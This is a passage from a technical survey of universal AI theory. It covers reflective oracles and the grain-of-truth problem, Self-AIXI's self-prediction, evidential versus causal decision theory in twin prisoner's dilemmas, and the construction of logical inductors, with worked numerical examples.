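- For every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in it always picks moves to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
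- Every player has a nearly best response in the class.

The oracle-based class fails the condition about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues show this by constructing a strategy that, at each step t, uses the oracle to find what the t-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so if it is the t-th program, its move at step t is one that the constructed strategy never makes at that step. Because this condition fails, the other conditions can all hold.

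Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result concerns games with small random changes to the payoffs. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal value. Adding a random real number to the payoffs gives exact equality probability zero, so the players stop randomising. They then either fail to predict each other or ignore a chance to exploit the other's predictable move.

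Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class of games is countable, which excludes payoffs with arbitrary real numbers added. This reply alone would be weak, since it only excludes the troublesome cases. Their stronger reply is that the oracle determines how to complete programs that get stuck, so it can adjust the players' beliefs until two moves have exactly equal value. In the two-strategy example, about 0.11 of the probability is missing after one head, so the oracle can set ζ's probability of a second head anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.91.

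In the uneven game, if player 1's prize for matching tails rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the oracle restores the tie by raising player 2's probability of heads from 1/3 to 0.375. This satisfies the theorem, but the solution depends heavily on the oracle, because the same oracle has to balance every player's beliefs exactly.

### One oracle for every player

Agents that share a reflective oracle share the probabilities of its answers, but each agent's queries get their own random answers. In Matching Pennies, each player can learn how likely the other is to show heads, but cannot see the result of the other's query.

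Players with different oracles can fail to predict one another. Suppose one driver's oracle favours keeping left and the other's favours keeping right. Each driver follows their own oracle and expects the other to choose the same side, so they crash. Experience could correct this mistake, because "always keep right" is an ordinary program that belongs to the class whichever oracle is used. But if an opponent's behaviour depends on a different oracle in a complicated way, the player's own class may contain no program that matches it. The grain-of-truth condition then fails, and the convergence theorems no longer apply.

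Wyeth and colleagues doubt that separate players would share an oracle, but they offer a partial defence of the assumption. People have roughly equal computing power and limited time, so their reasoning about one another's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it might stop. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. A convention about which side of the road to use plays part of an oracle's role, since each driver knows what to expect from the others and has a reason to comply.

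The assumption of a shared oracle is also easier to defend for machines with a common design. The limit-computable oracle comes from an explicit search, so two agents that run the same search with the queries in the same order approach the same oracle. Agents from unrelated developers would have no such reason to agree, and even agents with the same design could disagree while their searches were at different stages.

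Meulemans and colleagues object instead to the arbitrary way a reflective oracle assigns missing probability. They define an alternative oracle that answers questions only about the predictions of one universal mixture, and leaves the missing probability out of those predictions. They have to limit how often programs query this oracle, so agents can plan only approximately and a finite number of steps ahead, although both limits can loosen over time. Agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle, but the alternative is tied to a single prior, so agents that use it must agree on a prior as well as an oracle.

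## What changes when an agent also predicts its own actions?

AIXI plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step. An agent can instead predict its later actions from its past ones. Self-prediction reduces planning and lets the agent learn that its hardware sometimes fails. It can also make the agent's choices evidence about similar agents, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent should act on such evidence.

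### Planning one step ahead

AIXI searches the tree of possible futures again at every step, without saving the results of earlier searches. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed Self-AIXI, which searches only one step ahead. It has a mixture ξ over environments, which learns from percepts, and a mixture ζ over policies, which learns from the agent's own actions. The second mixture is its self-model. After a history h, Self-AIXI chooses the action a with the highest value of

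Q(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h a) · [r + γ · V(h a e)]

where r is the reward in percept e, γ is the discount factor and V is the value of the future if the agent's later actions follow ζ's predictions. V contains no maximum, so it measures what the agent expects to get, which may be less than the best it could get.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent that wants to cross from one island to another but would rather stay put than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose crossing is worth 1, staying 0.6 and drowning 0, and Self-AIXI's model of itself gives swimming and sinking a probability of 1/2 each. Jumping in is then worth 0.5, so Self-AIXI stays. AIXI would jump, because it assumes it will make the right choice in the water.

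Now suppose that storms sometimes wash the agent into the sea. Each time, it compares swimming with sinking and swims, and the self-model's probability of swimming rises. Once that probability passes 0.6, the agent jumps in without waiting for a storm. It still plans only one step, but its self-model predicts that it will then swim, so it behaves like a two-step planner. The self-model can learn this improved behaviour too, which makes the agent behave like a planner with a longer horizon. This is why Self-AIXI might converge to full planning.

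Catt and colleagues also compared rough, computable versions of the two agents. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### When an agent doubts itself

Without the storms, the agent never enters the water, so its self-model gets no evidence about what the agent would do there. Catt and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". It concerns the gap between the best achievable value and the value of following the self-model. The expected gap after the worst possible next action must be at most 1 + α times the expected gap after the agent's actual action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, the first gap can be at most about 11 per cent larger than the second. On the island, the gap is 0.5 after jumping and zero after staying, so the assumption fails for every α.

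The proof needs this assumption because the best action may be one that the agent never takes. Let β be the most that a one-step improvement could still gain, and let δ be the largest expected gap. The gap now is at most β plus the discounted gap at the next step, which the assumption limits to (1 + α)δ. Therefore

δ ≤ β + γ(1 + α)δ, so δ ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the gap is at most about 18β. As the self-model becomes accurate, β goes to zero and so does the gap.

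Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except in some exotic classes of environments. Meulemans and colleagues refuted this by showing that the assumption can fail for Solomonoff mixtures. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a programming language for which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though the true world is among its hypotheses. The construction adapts Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, so it leaves open whether a more natural language would cause the same failure. But the island example suggests that the problem does not require a very exotic setup. Wyeth complains that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion", which seems fair, because in the island example the agent would have to know that it would swim without ever having jumped.

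Meulemans and colleagues avoid the assumption by letting the number of planning steps grow without limit. This restores convergence but also brings back much of the planning that Self-AIXI was designed to avoid.

The convergence proof had another gap, because it requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be in the class of policies that its self-model covers, and Catt et al. did not find a suitable class. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. separately supplied one, the class of oracle-using policies that also solves the grain of truth problem. This class contains Self-AIXI's own policy, so the self-model converges to the agent's true behaviour in the situations the agent meets. The self-model may still be wrong about situations the agent avoids, such as being in the water.

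### Playing against a twin

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about the environment only on percepts, so it learns nothing about the world from its own actions. This can matter when the world contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two copies of an AI system play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

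An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) treats its twin's choice as fixed, though unknown. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p whatever p is, so the agent always defects, even against an exact copy.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead asks what each choice would indicate about the twin's choice. Let c be the probability that the twin acts as the agent does. Then

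- cooperating is worth 3c + 0 · (1 − c) = 3c;
- defecting is worth 1 · c + 5 · (1 − c) = 5 − 4c.

EDT therefore recommends cooperating when c is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. At c = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At c = 0.5, the twin's choice is unrelated to the agent's, and defecting is worth 3 while cooperating is worth 1.5.

Twins who follow EDT get 3 each, while twins who follow CDT get 1 each. A defender of CDT can reply that each EDT twin would have got 5 by defecting, since the other was cooperating anyway. A defender of EDT can answer that exact copies never reach that outcome. The two defenders disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice, and comparing payoffs does not settle which of them is right.

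### A robot that learns when not to trust itself

Wyeth proposes self-reflective AIXI, an agent that treats its actions as evidence and also predicts its later actions. The name is short for "action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective oracle Solomonoff induction". Like joint AIXI, the agent applies one mixture to the whole string of actions and percepts. Its hypotheses can use a reflective oracle, which lets them generate the agent's own actions, as joint AIXI's hypotheses cannot, so the standard convergence theorems apply. The agent plans one step ahead and uses the mixture to predict what it will do afterwards.

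The proposal is partly meant to deal with corrupted actions. One example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its later actions instead of predicting them. Wyeth argues that it would therefore keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its record that it tends to misbehave there. If a clean room is worth 1, a wrecked room 0 and staying outside 0.6, a robot that expects to misbehave half the time values entering at 0.5, so it stays out.

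The numbers are the same as in the island example, where the agent's self-doubt was a mistake. Planning several steps ahead would get the swimmer across, but it would also send the robot back into the radiation. Wyeth acknowledges this trade-off. An agent needs experience to tell the two cases apart, and its self-doubt may prevent it from getting that experience.

Wyeth gives two conditions that together ensure the agent's estimates for every action converge to the correct values. The first is that programs with the oracle can reproduce both the environment and the way the hardware corrupts actions. The second is that the corruption always leaves each action some fixed minimum chance of occurring, which forces the agent to try every action. But the agent does not compensate for every fault. If the hardware always swaps two actions, the agent still selects the one it wants and gets the other.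 Wyeth finds this acceptable, arguing that a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to happen.

Wyeth also tried to prove that the agent behaves like AIXI when its hardware is reliable. Wyeth later noted that the proof is broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and that the theorem is probably false as stated. Under the proposed theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment would be nearly optimal if it started out nearly certain that it would keep using the same decision rule. If this were true, a designer could build in self-trust and still leave the agent able to learn about corruption.

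### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues develop a broader theory of agents that predict themselves, which they call embedded Bayesian agents. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a universe, which consists of a policy for the agent and an environment that may contain other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on both its own actions and its percepts.

These beliefs can link the agent's policy π to its environment ν. The strength of the link in a given universe is

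S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the pair, and w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes that contain π and ν respectively. Suppose an agent may have policy A or B, with equal probability, and expects another agent to share its policy with probability 0.9. A universe in which both have policy A has a weight of 0.45, whereas separate beliefs would give it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. S is therefore about 0.85 bits, and the limit on the agent's total prediction error falls from 2 bits to about 1.15. If the two policies differ, the limit rises to about 4.3 bits. Averaged over the agent's own prior, linked beliefs never predict worse than separate ones.

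Meulemans and colleagues then apply this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The players care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to cooperate to protect its reputation. They are identical but don't know it. Each gives a prior probability of α that the other player has the same policy as itself, and 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same prior.

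Let m_k be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in the first k rounds if its opponent does. Under the first hypothesis, k rounds of mutual defection have probability m_k, because there is only one policy to draw. Under the second, they have probability m_k². The probability that the players are copies therefore rises to

α / (α + (1 − α) · m_k)

With these payoffs, a player cooperates once the probability that the two players are copies exceeds 1/2. Suppose α is 0.3, and m_k is 1 at the start, 0.6 after one round and 0.4 after two. The probability is then 0.30, 0.42 and 0.52, so both players defect twice and cooperate from the third round on. But if enough policies in the prior always defect, m_k may never fall below about 0.43, and then both players defect forever.

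The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares a single pair of each kind, and there are far more pairs of different agents than of identical ones. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior links policies with environments to some degree, whatever the programming language, but not that the link is strong enough for cooperation in any particular game.

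### Equilibria with linked choices

The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that when one player switches strategy, the others' strategies stay the same, which may not be true of copies. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two other kinds of equilibrium:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions indicate. These beliefs must match what actually happens, but they need not be right about actions that no one takes.
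- In an embedded equilibrium, all the agents also share one rule for what the others would do if an agent acted differently. The rule might reflect the fact that a designer gave them all the same program.

If, under the shared rule, everyone else would carry on as before, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If a twin would switch too, mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium. The definition makes the disagreement between CDT and EDT precise but does not determine which rule is correct.

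Embedded Bayesian agents whose hypotheses include the true universe converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria when they play a known game repeatedly. If they all use the same mixture of hypotheses, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. The results are much weaker when the agents must also learn the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, since each agent may believe that any other action would be disastrous. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the agents are doing well.

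### The reflective universal inductor

These theorems need a class of universes that contains the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues show that both reflective oracles and their own alternative oracle can provide such a class. The alternative oracle answers questions only about one universal mixture, which they call the reflective universal inductor.

The reflective universal inductor and reflective oracles treat programs that get stuck differently. Suppose a mixture gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to a program that prints 1 with probability 1/2, prints 0 with probability 1/4 and otherwise gets stuck. The reflective universal inductor assigns probability 0.5 to a 1 and 0.375 to a 0, and leaves the remaining 0.125 unassigned. A reflective oracle can divide that remainder between the two symbols in any proportion, so the probability of a 1 can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.625.

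| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query asks about | the output of any program that uses the oracle | the predictions of one universal mixture |
| Probability lost when programs get stuck | the oracle assigns it arbitrarily | it stays out of the predictions |
| Priors | agents may have different ones | all agents must share one |
| Queries | no limit | a program must set a limit before it starts querying for each output bit |
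| Planning | exact, with an infinite horizon | approximate, with a finite horizon that may grow |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original method, but its agents can only approximate the best action, because choosing it exactly can take infinitely many queries. Meulemans and colleagues concede that arbitrary completion does little harm to prediction in computable environments, where the convergence theorem and the error bound still hold. They don't know whether a given prior determines a unique inductor, so the inductor may also be somewhat arbitrary.

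### Should an agent treat its choices as evidence?

Critics of EDT often use the example of a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, in a world where smoking is harmless. Choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, although abstaining would not prevent cancer. Joint AIXI can make the same mistake by choosing an action that correlates with a high reward without causing it.

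The usual reply is that the correlation disappears once the agent knows enough about itself. A person who already feels the desire to smoke learns nothing more about their genes by lighting a cigarette. Likewise, if an agent's rewards have already revealed which world it is in, its next action adds no information. The correlation between exact copies remains however well each copy knows its own desires, because the same computation produces both choices. The reply is reasonable for agents with a long history, but it helps little when an agent must decide before it has the relevant evidence.

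Too much self-knowledge creates another difficulty. An agent that has read its own source code may be almost certain what it will do, and EDT then has to evaluate actions the agent almost never takes. Wyeth notes that the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero, but leaves open how the agent behaves as these probabilities become tiny. Its estimates might depend on strange hypotheses. For example, if a robot would turn left only when radiation had damaged its circuits, turning left would look dangerous even if it were harmless.

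The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. Suppose both twins have always cooperated and are almost certain to do so again. If the remaining probability is on both defecting, a twin expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the remaining probability is on one twin defecting alone, that twin expects a payoff of 5 from defecting, so it defects. The record of mutual cooperation fits both beliefs equally well, so the twins cannot learn from it which is right.

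It is also unclear whether agents need EDT to cooperate with copies. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that reason causally but do not know the rules of the game. These agents also learn to cooperate if they give enough prior weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies their moves. They wrongly believe that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate, but nothing they observe contradicts this. The paper argues that the copying hypothesis is ad hoc, whereas Occam's razor supports the hypothesis that the agents are identical. This argument is weak for a universal mixture, because a program that returns the agent's own move is also very short. Wyeth points out that with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's separate mixtures and a single joint mixture assign probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. Their predictions therefore agree in the long run on the actual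 history, and the choice between them matters mainly for early decisions and for actions the agent has not tried.

Mistaken evidential reasoning need not do much harm in a repeated game. Suppose an agent cooperates because it wrongly thinks its opponent is a copy of itself. The first time their moves differ, the agent can rule out an exact copy and return to defecting, having lost one round. In a game played once, it cannot correct the mistake.

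Meulemans and colleagues also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that CDT has its own defect. In some of Ahmed's thought experiments, CDT makes dynamically inconsistent choices and EDT does not. A CDT agent may adopt a plan and then abandon it when the time comes to act, even though it has learned nothing unexpected.

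## How does a logical inductor set probabilities on statements not yet proved?

An agent can have another agent's source code and still not know what the other will do, because running the program would take too long. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot treats a very likely but unproved statement the same as one that is almost certainly false. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a finer judgment, such as the probability that the program will cooperate, before anyone has found a proof either way.

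Uncertainty about a statement not yet proved is a case of logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet worked out. Enough thinking will reveal what a known program outputs, whereas it can't reveal how a coin landed in another room.

### Why probability theory leaves no room for logical uncertainty

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A basic law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. Someone who has not calculated the digit would like to give φ a probability of 10 per cent, but that would break the law. The statistician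 I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

A well-known defence of the laws of probability runs into the same difficulty. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose probabilities break the laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that this standard is implausibly strict for logical facts. If someone sells a 10-cent ticket that pays $1 if φ is true, a bookie who has calculated the digit and found a 7 can buy it and gain 90 cents without risk. Only a reasoner who knew every logical fact would be safe from every such bookie.

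Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the law about implications could be suspended until somebody proves the implication. But this leaves open what probability the reasoner should give φ in the meantime.

More computing power would not solve the problem either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute probabilities that give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and add up correctly for statements that exclude one another. If a program could, it could also go through all arithmetical sentences in order and put either the sentence or its negation on a list, always keeping the probability that the whole list is true above zero. At least one of the two choices keeps it above zero, and the program can find such a choice by calculating the probabilities more and more precisely. The full list would be a consistent theory that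 contained all the theorems and settled every arithmetical question. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can write out such a theory.

Probabilities of this kind can be limit-computable, but Mercier and colleagues show that they cannot be if they also meet a natural requirement: the probability of "every number has property F" must equal the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all have it. The only probabilities that meet this requirement give 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood, and these lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

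A logical inductor avoids both results because it meets weaker requirements. Its probabilities on each day are computable but may break the laws of probability. They obey those laws only in the limit, and even there they may fail the extra requirement about "every number".

### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of a Dutch book but limit the bookie's computing time. They also allow the reasoner to lose some money, as long as no bookie can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. Their criterion has five parts.

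On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. If the price is 0.30, anyone may buy a share in φ from the reasoner, or sell one to it, for 30 cents. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The prices form a kind of spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner believes only what it has written down, which separates its present beliefs from what it could work out with more effort. Similarly, most people know that 1 + 1 is even but have to count before they can say whether a sum of fourteen 1s is.

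A separate program, called the deductive process, releases a growing list of proved statements. The list on day n, D_n, might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The inductor is not told what the sentences mean. If basic sentences are numbered, it might learn one day that #8517 is false and that either #92305 or #19666 is true.

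A **world** marks every sentence as true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and follows the rules of logic for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true in some plausible worlds and false in others until the deductive process settles it.

A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. The program must write its strategy for day n in polynomial time, that is, within a number of steps such as n² or 5n³, so the time limit grows each day.

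A trader can make money without any information about whether the sentences it trades are true. One strategy compares φ with "not not φ", then buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive, trading a number of shares equal to the difference in price. If φ is priced at 0.40 and "not not φ" at 0.46, it buys 0.06 shares of φ and sells 0.06 shares of the other. The two holdings cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 0.06 × 0.06 dollars, or about a third of a cent. A trader can contribute by correcting one kind of inconsistency, whereas every hypothesis in Solomonoff's method has to predict the data.

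**Exploitation.** Write T_i for the shares and cash that a trader gains or gives up on day i, and W(T₁ + … + T_n) for what all of them together are worth in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + T_n) : n is any day and W is any world plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, there is a fixed amount that the trader could never lose more than, but no limit to what it might gain.

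Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, the amount it has spent by day 9 on shares that might still be worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its gains keep growing without limit, so it exploits the market.

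A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the process proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader has gained at least $5. If the prices never change, the trader can do this repeatedly.

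A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. This criterion restricts how the prices behave over time but guarantees nothing about any particular day. The prices can include large mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't let any one trader win without limit. For example, a logical inductor can price every sentence at 0 on day 23, because a trader can gain only a finite amount from one day's mistakes.

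### Pricing the digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues use a list of digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, where the statement for day n is "the nth digit on the list is a 7". The positions grow so quickly that no trader can calculate the digit by day n. If the statements were instead about the ordinary nth digit of π, a trader would have time to calculate it by day n, and could exploit prices that did not approach 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.

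Suppose the price of each day's statement stayed at 0.15, and one digit in ten on the list is a 7. A trader that sold one share in each of 1,000 statements would take in $150. Once the deductive process had settled them all, the trader would owe $1 on each of the shares whose statements were true, about 100 in all. It would gain about $50, or 5 cents a share.

But a trader that sells a share every day does not exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit. Proofs about such distant digits take so long that the trader might have sold 1,000 shares before the process settled any of them. In some plausible world all 1,000 digits are 7s, and the trader has lost $850.

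The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof solves this by selling one share at a time and waiting until the process settles that statement before selling another. At any time it risks at most 85 cents on the unsettled share, on top of anything it lost in an early run of 7s. It gains an average of 5 cents a share, so over time its total gains exceed any limit.

Even checking whether a statement is settled can take longer than a trader is allowed, so on day n the trader runs the check for at most n steps and treats the statement as unsettled if the check hasn't finished. This may delay the next sale for a long time, but the criterion has no deadline for profits.

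The same method works against any recurring error. If the price returned to 0.06 infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days and gain about 4 cents a share. The price that the inductor gives to the nth statement on day n must therefore approach 0.10. The price of each statement then moves to 0 or 1 once the process has settled that digit.

This conclusion holds only if traders can find no pattern in the digits. Suppose a fifth of the digits for even-numbered days were 7s and none for odd-numbered days were. The overall frequency would still be one in ten. But a trader that bought at 0.10 on even days would gain about 10 cents a share, so the prices would have to approach 0.20 on even days and 0 on odd ones. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that the digits look random to traders, in the sense that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick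 out an infinite selection in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Many other results about what logical inductors learn are proved similarly, by showing that some trader could exploit any market without the desired property.

### Why traders must respond smoothly to prices

A trader's orders depend on the day's prices, and the reasoner has to choose those prices with the orders in mind. Because of this circularity, the reasoner can't withstand some trading strategies, whatever prices it chooses.

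Logicians can construct a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. At a price of 49 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 51 cents. At 50 cents, χ is false and the trader gains 50 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price, and it can repeat the trade on later days with new sentences of this kind. If the criterion allowed such traders, no market could satisfy it.

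Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot cause a sudden jump in the order. They ensure this by limiting what a strategy may contain. It can use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and the reciprocal of any quantity after raising it to at least 1. (An unrestricted reciprocal would jump at zero.)

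A continuous version of the trader might buy one share at 0.49 or below, sell one at 0.51 or above, and change its order linearly between those prices. At 0.50 it does nothing, so the reasoner loses nothing at that price. At 0.499 the trader buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents, and at 0.4999 it gains only about half a cent. The trader can react more sharply each day, which forces the price closer and closer to 0.50.

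One can think of the rule as limiting how precisely traders see prices. A reflective oracle avoids a similar problem by answering at random, whereas a logical inductor's prices are definite numbers and the imprecision is in how traders respond to them.

The continuity restriction limits traders very little, because a trader can replace any sharp threshold with a steep slope and keep nearly all its profit from a market that is wrong by a clear margin. The example of χ also shows that some such restriction is unavoidable if the reasoner is to price sentences about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest one alternative to continuity, which is to hide the prices from traders and let them see only random "true" or "false" answers, drawn with probabilities equal to the prices.

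### Finding prices that a trader cannot beat

The algorithm has three components, called the market maker, the budgeter and the trading firm.

The market maker takes a single strategy for the day and finds prices at which it gains almost nothing. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the strategy buys at the old prices

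Sales count as negative purchases, and the rule changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The rule is continuous because the strategy is, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged.

At these prices the strategy cannot make money. If it were buying φ below $1, the rule would raise the price, and if it were selling φ above $0, the rule would lower it. The strategy must therefore be buying at $1, selling at $0 or not trading, and φ is never worth more than $1 or less than $0.

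For example, suppose a strategy buys 0.6 − p shares of a sentence when the price is p. At a price of 0.2, it buys 0.4 shares, so the rule raises the price to 0.6, where the strategy stops trading. If a strategy buys one share at any price, the only fixed point is a price of 1.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program cannot write out in full. The market maker instead tries sets of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader's gain from day n's trades is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. It can check this because the strategy involves finitely many sentences, and there are finitely many ways to mark them true or false. The limits for all the days add up to $1, so if only one trader faces the market maker, that trader can never gain more than $1 in total.

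The market maker does not use what the deductive process has proved. If the only trader bought a share of "1 + 1 = 3" every day at any price, the market maker would keep pricing that sentence at or near $1, and the trader would lose about a dollar a day. The other two components prevent this.

### Budgets and the trading firm

The budgeter stops a trader from losing more than a fixed budget of b dollars. It calculates what the trader's past trades are worth in each world that is still plausible. If the trader has already lost b dollars or more in any of these worlds, the budgeter cancels all its further trades. Otherwise it scales down the day's trades, if necessary, so that the trader's losses cannot exceed b dollars. Suppose a trader with a $5 budget is down $3 in the worst plausible world, and the day's orders could lose another $4 there. The trader has only $2 left to lose, so the budgeter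 halves every order.

The trading firm combines all polynomial-time traders into one. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the firm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. This list includes every polynomial-time trader. On day n, the firm runs a program for only as many steps as its paired polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the firm treats it as making no trades that day.

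The firm doesn't know what budget a trader needs, so it includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. Its strategy for day n is

F_n = Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · B_n(k, b)

where B_n(k, b) is the strategy of the kth trader on the list after the budgeter has applied a budget of b dollars. Trader k joins on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. The infinite sum over budgets is not a problem, because copies with large enough budgets all trade identically and the firm can add up their weights in one step.

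Each day, the firm computes its strategy from the earlier prices. The market maker then finds prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing. These are the logical inductor's prices for the day.

A simplified firm with only traders 2 and 3 shows how such prices can improve. Their copies have total weights of 1/4 and 1/8. For each new statement of a certain kind, trader 2 buys 0.9 − p shares at price p and trader 3 buys 0.3 − p. The firm's orders cancel out at p = 0.70, the weighted average of 0.9 and 0.3. At this price trader 2 buys 0.2 shares and loses 14 cents if the statement turns out false. After about seven such losses it has lost a dollar, and its copy with a $1 budget has almost nothing left. Trader 2's remaining copies have a total weight of 1/8, so the price falls to about 0.60. After another dollar of losses the price falls to about 0.50, and further losses lower it to 0.42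 and then toward 0.30.

A trader's influence therefore halves with roughly every dollar it loses. Programs that predict badly also lose influence in Solomonoff's mixture. But unlike Bayes' rule, the budgeter never increases the influence of a successful trader. A trader bets its winnings only if its own strategy includes doing so.

### Why beating the firm beats every trader

Each copy with a budget of b dollars can lose at most b dollars. The whole firm can therefore lose at most $2, the weighted sum of these limits. The market maker keeps the firm's total gain below $1.

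Suppose, for contradiction, that trader k exploits the market and its possible losses never reach b dollars. The budgeter then never interferes with the copy that has this budget. (Joining on day k instead of day 1 changes the trader's total by a fixed amount, which a larger b can cover.) The other copies together lose at most $2, so in every plausible world

firm's total ≥ 2^(−k−b) × this copy's total − 2

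The copy's total has no upper limit, so the firm's total has none either. This contradicts the fact that the firm's total is always below $1, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

The inequality also limits how much each trader can win. Since the firm's total is below $1, the copy's total must be below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit is $98,304 for trader 10 with a $5 budget, and about 10^32 dollars for trader 100 with the same budget. Actual winnings may be far smaller, but with limits this large, the proof guarantees little about a pattern that only a trader far down the list can detect. The inductor might price such a pattern wrongly for an enormous number of days without violating the criterion.

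### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of each day's calculation "abysmal" but give no formula for it. They describe it as "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the firm lists traders and the market maker tries prices.

Searching for prices takes an enormous amount of computation. If the firm's strategy mentions only 30 sentences, there are about a billion ways to mark them true or false. Even if the market maker considered only prices in whole cents, it would have about 10^60 combinations to choose from, and the fixed-point theorem gives no method for finding the right one. The polynomial time limit applies to each trader but not to the inductor, which has to simulate more and more traders and then find prices that limit the profit from their combined trades.

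One could reduce the computation needed by admitting fewer traders, such as only those that run in linear time. The same construction works, but the resulting inductor would miss patterns that only the excluded traders could exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a general trade-off between how long an inductor runs each day and how many days its prices take to converge, but they don't work out the details. No program can compute in general how many days convergence will take.

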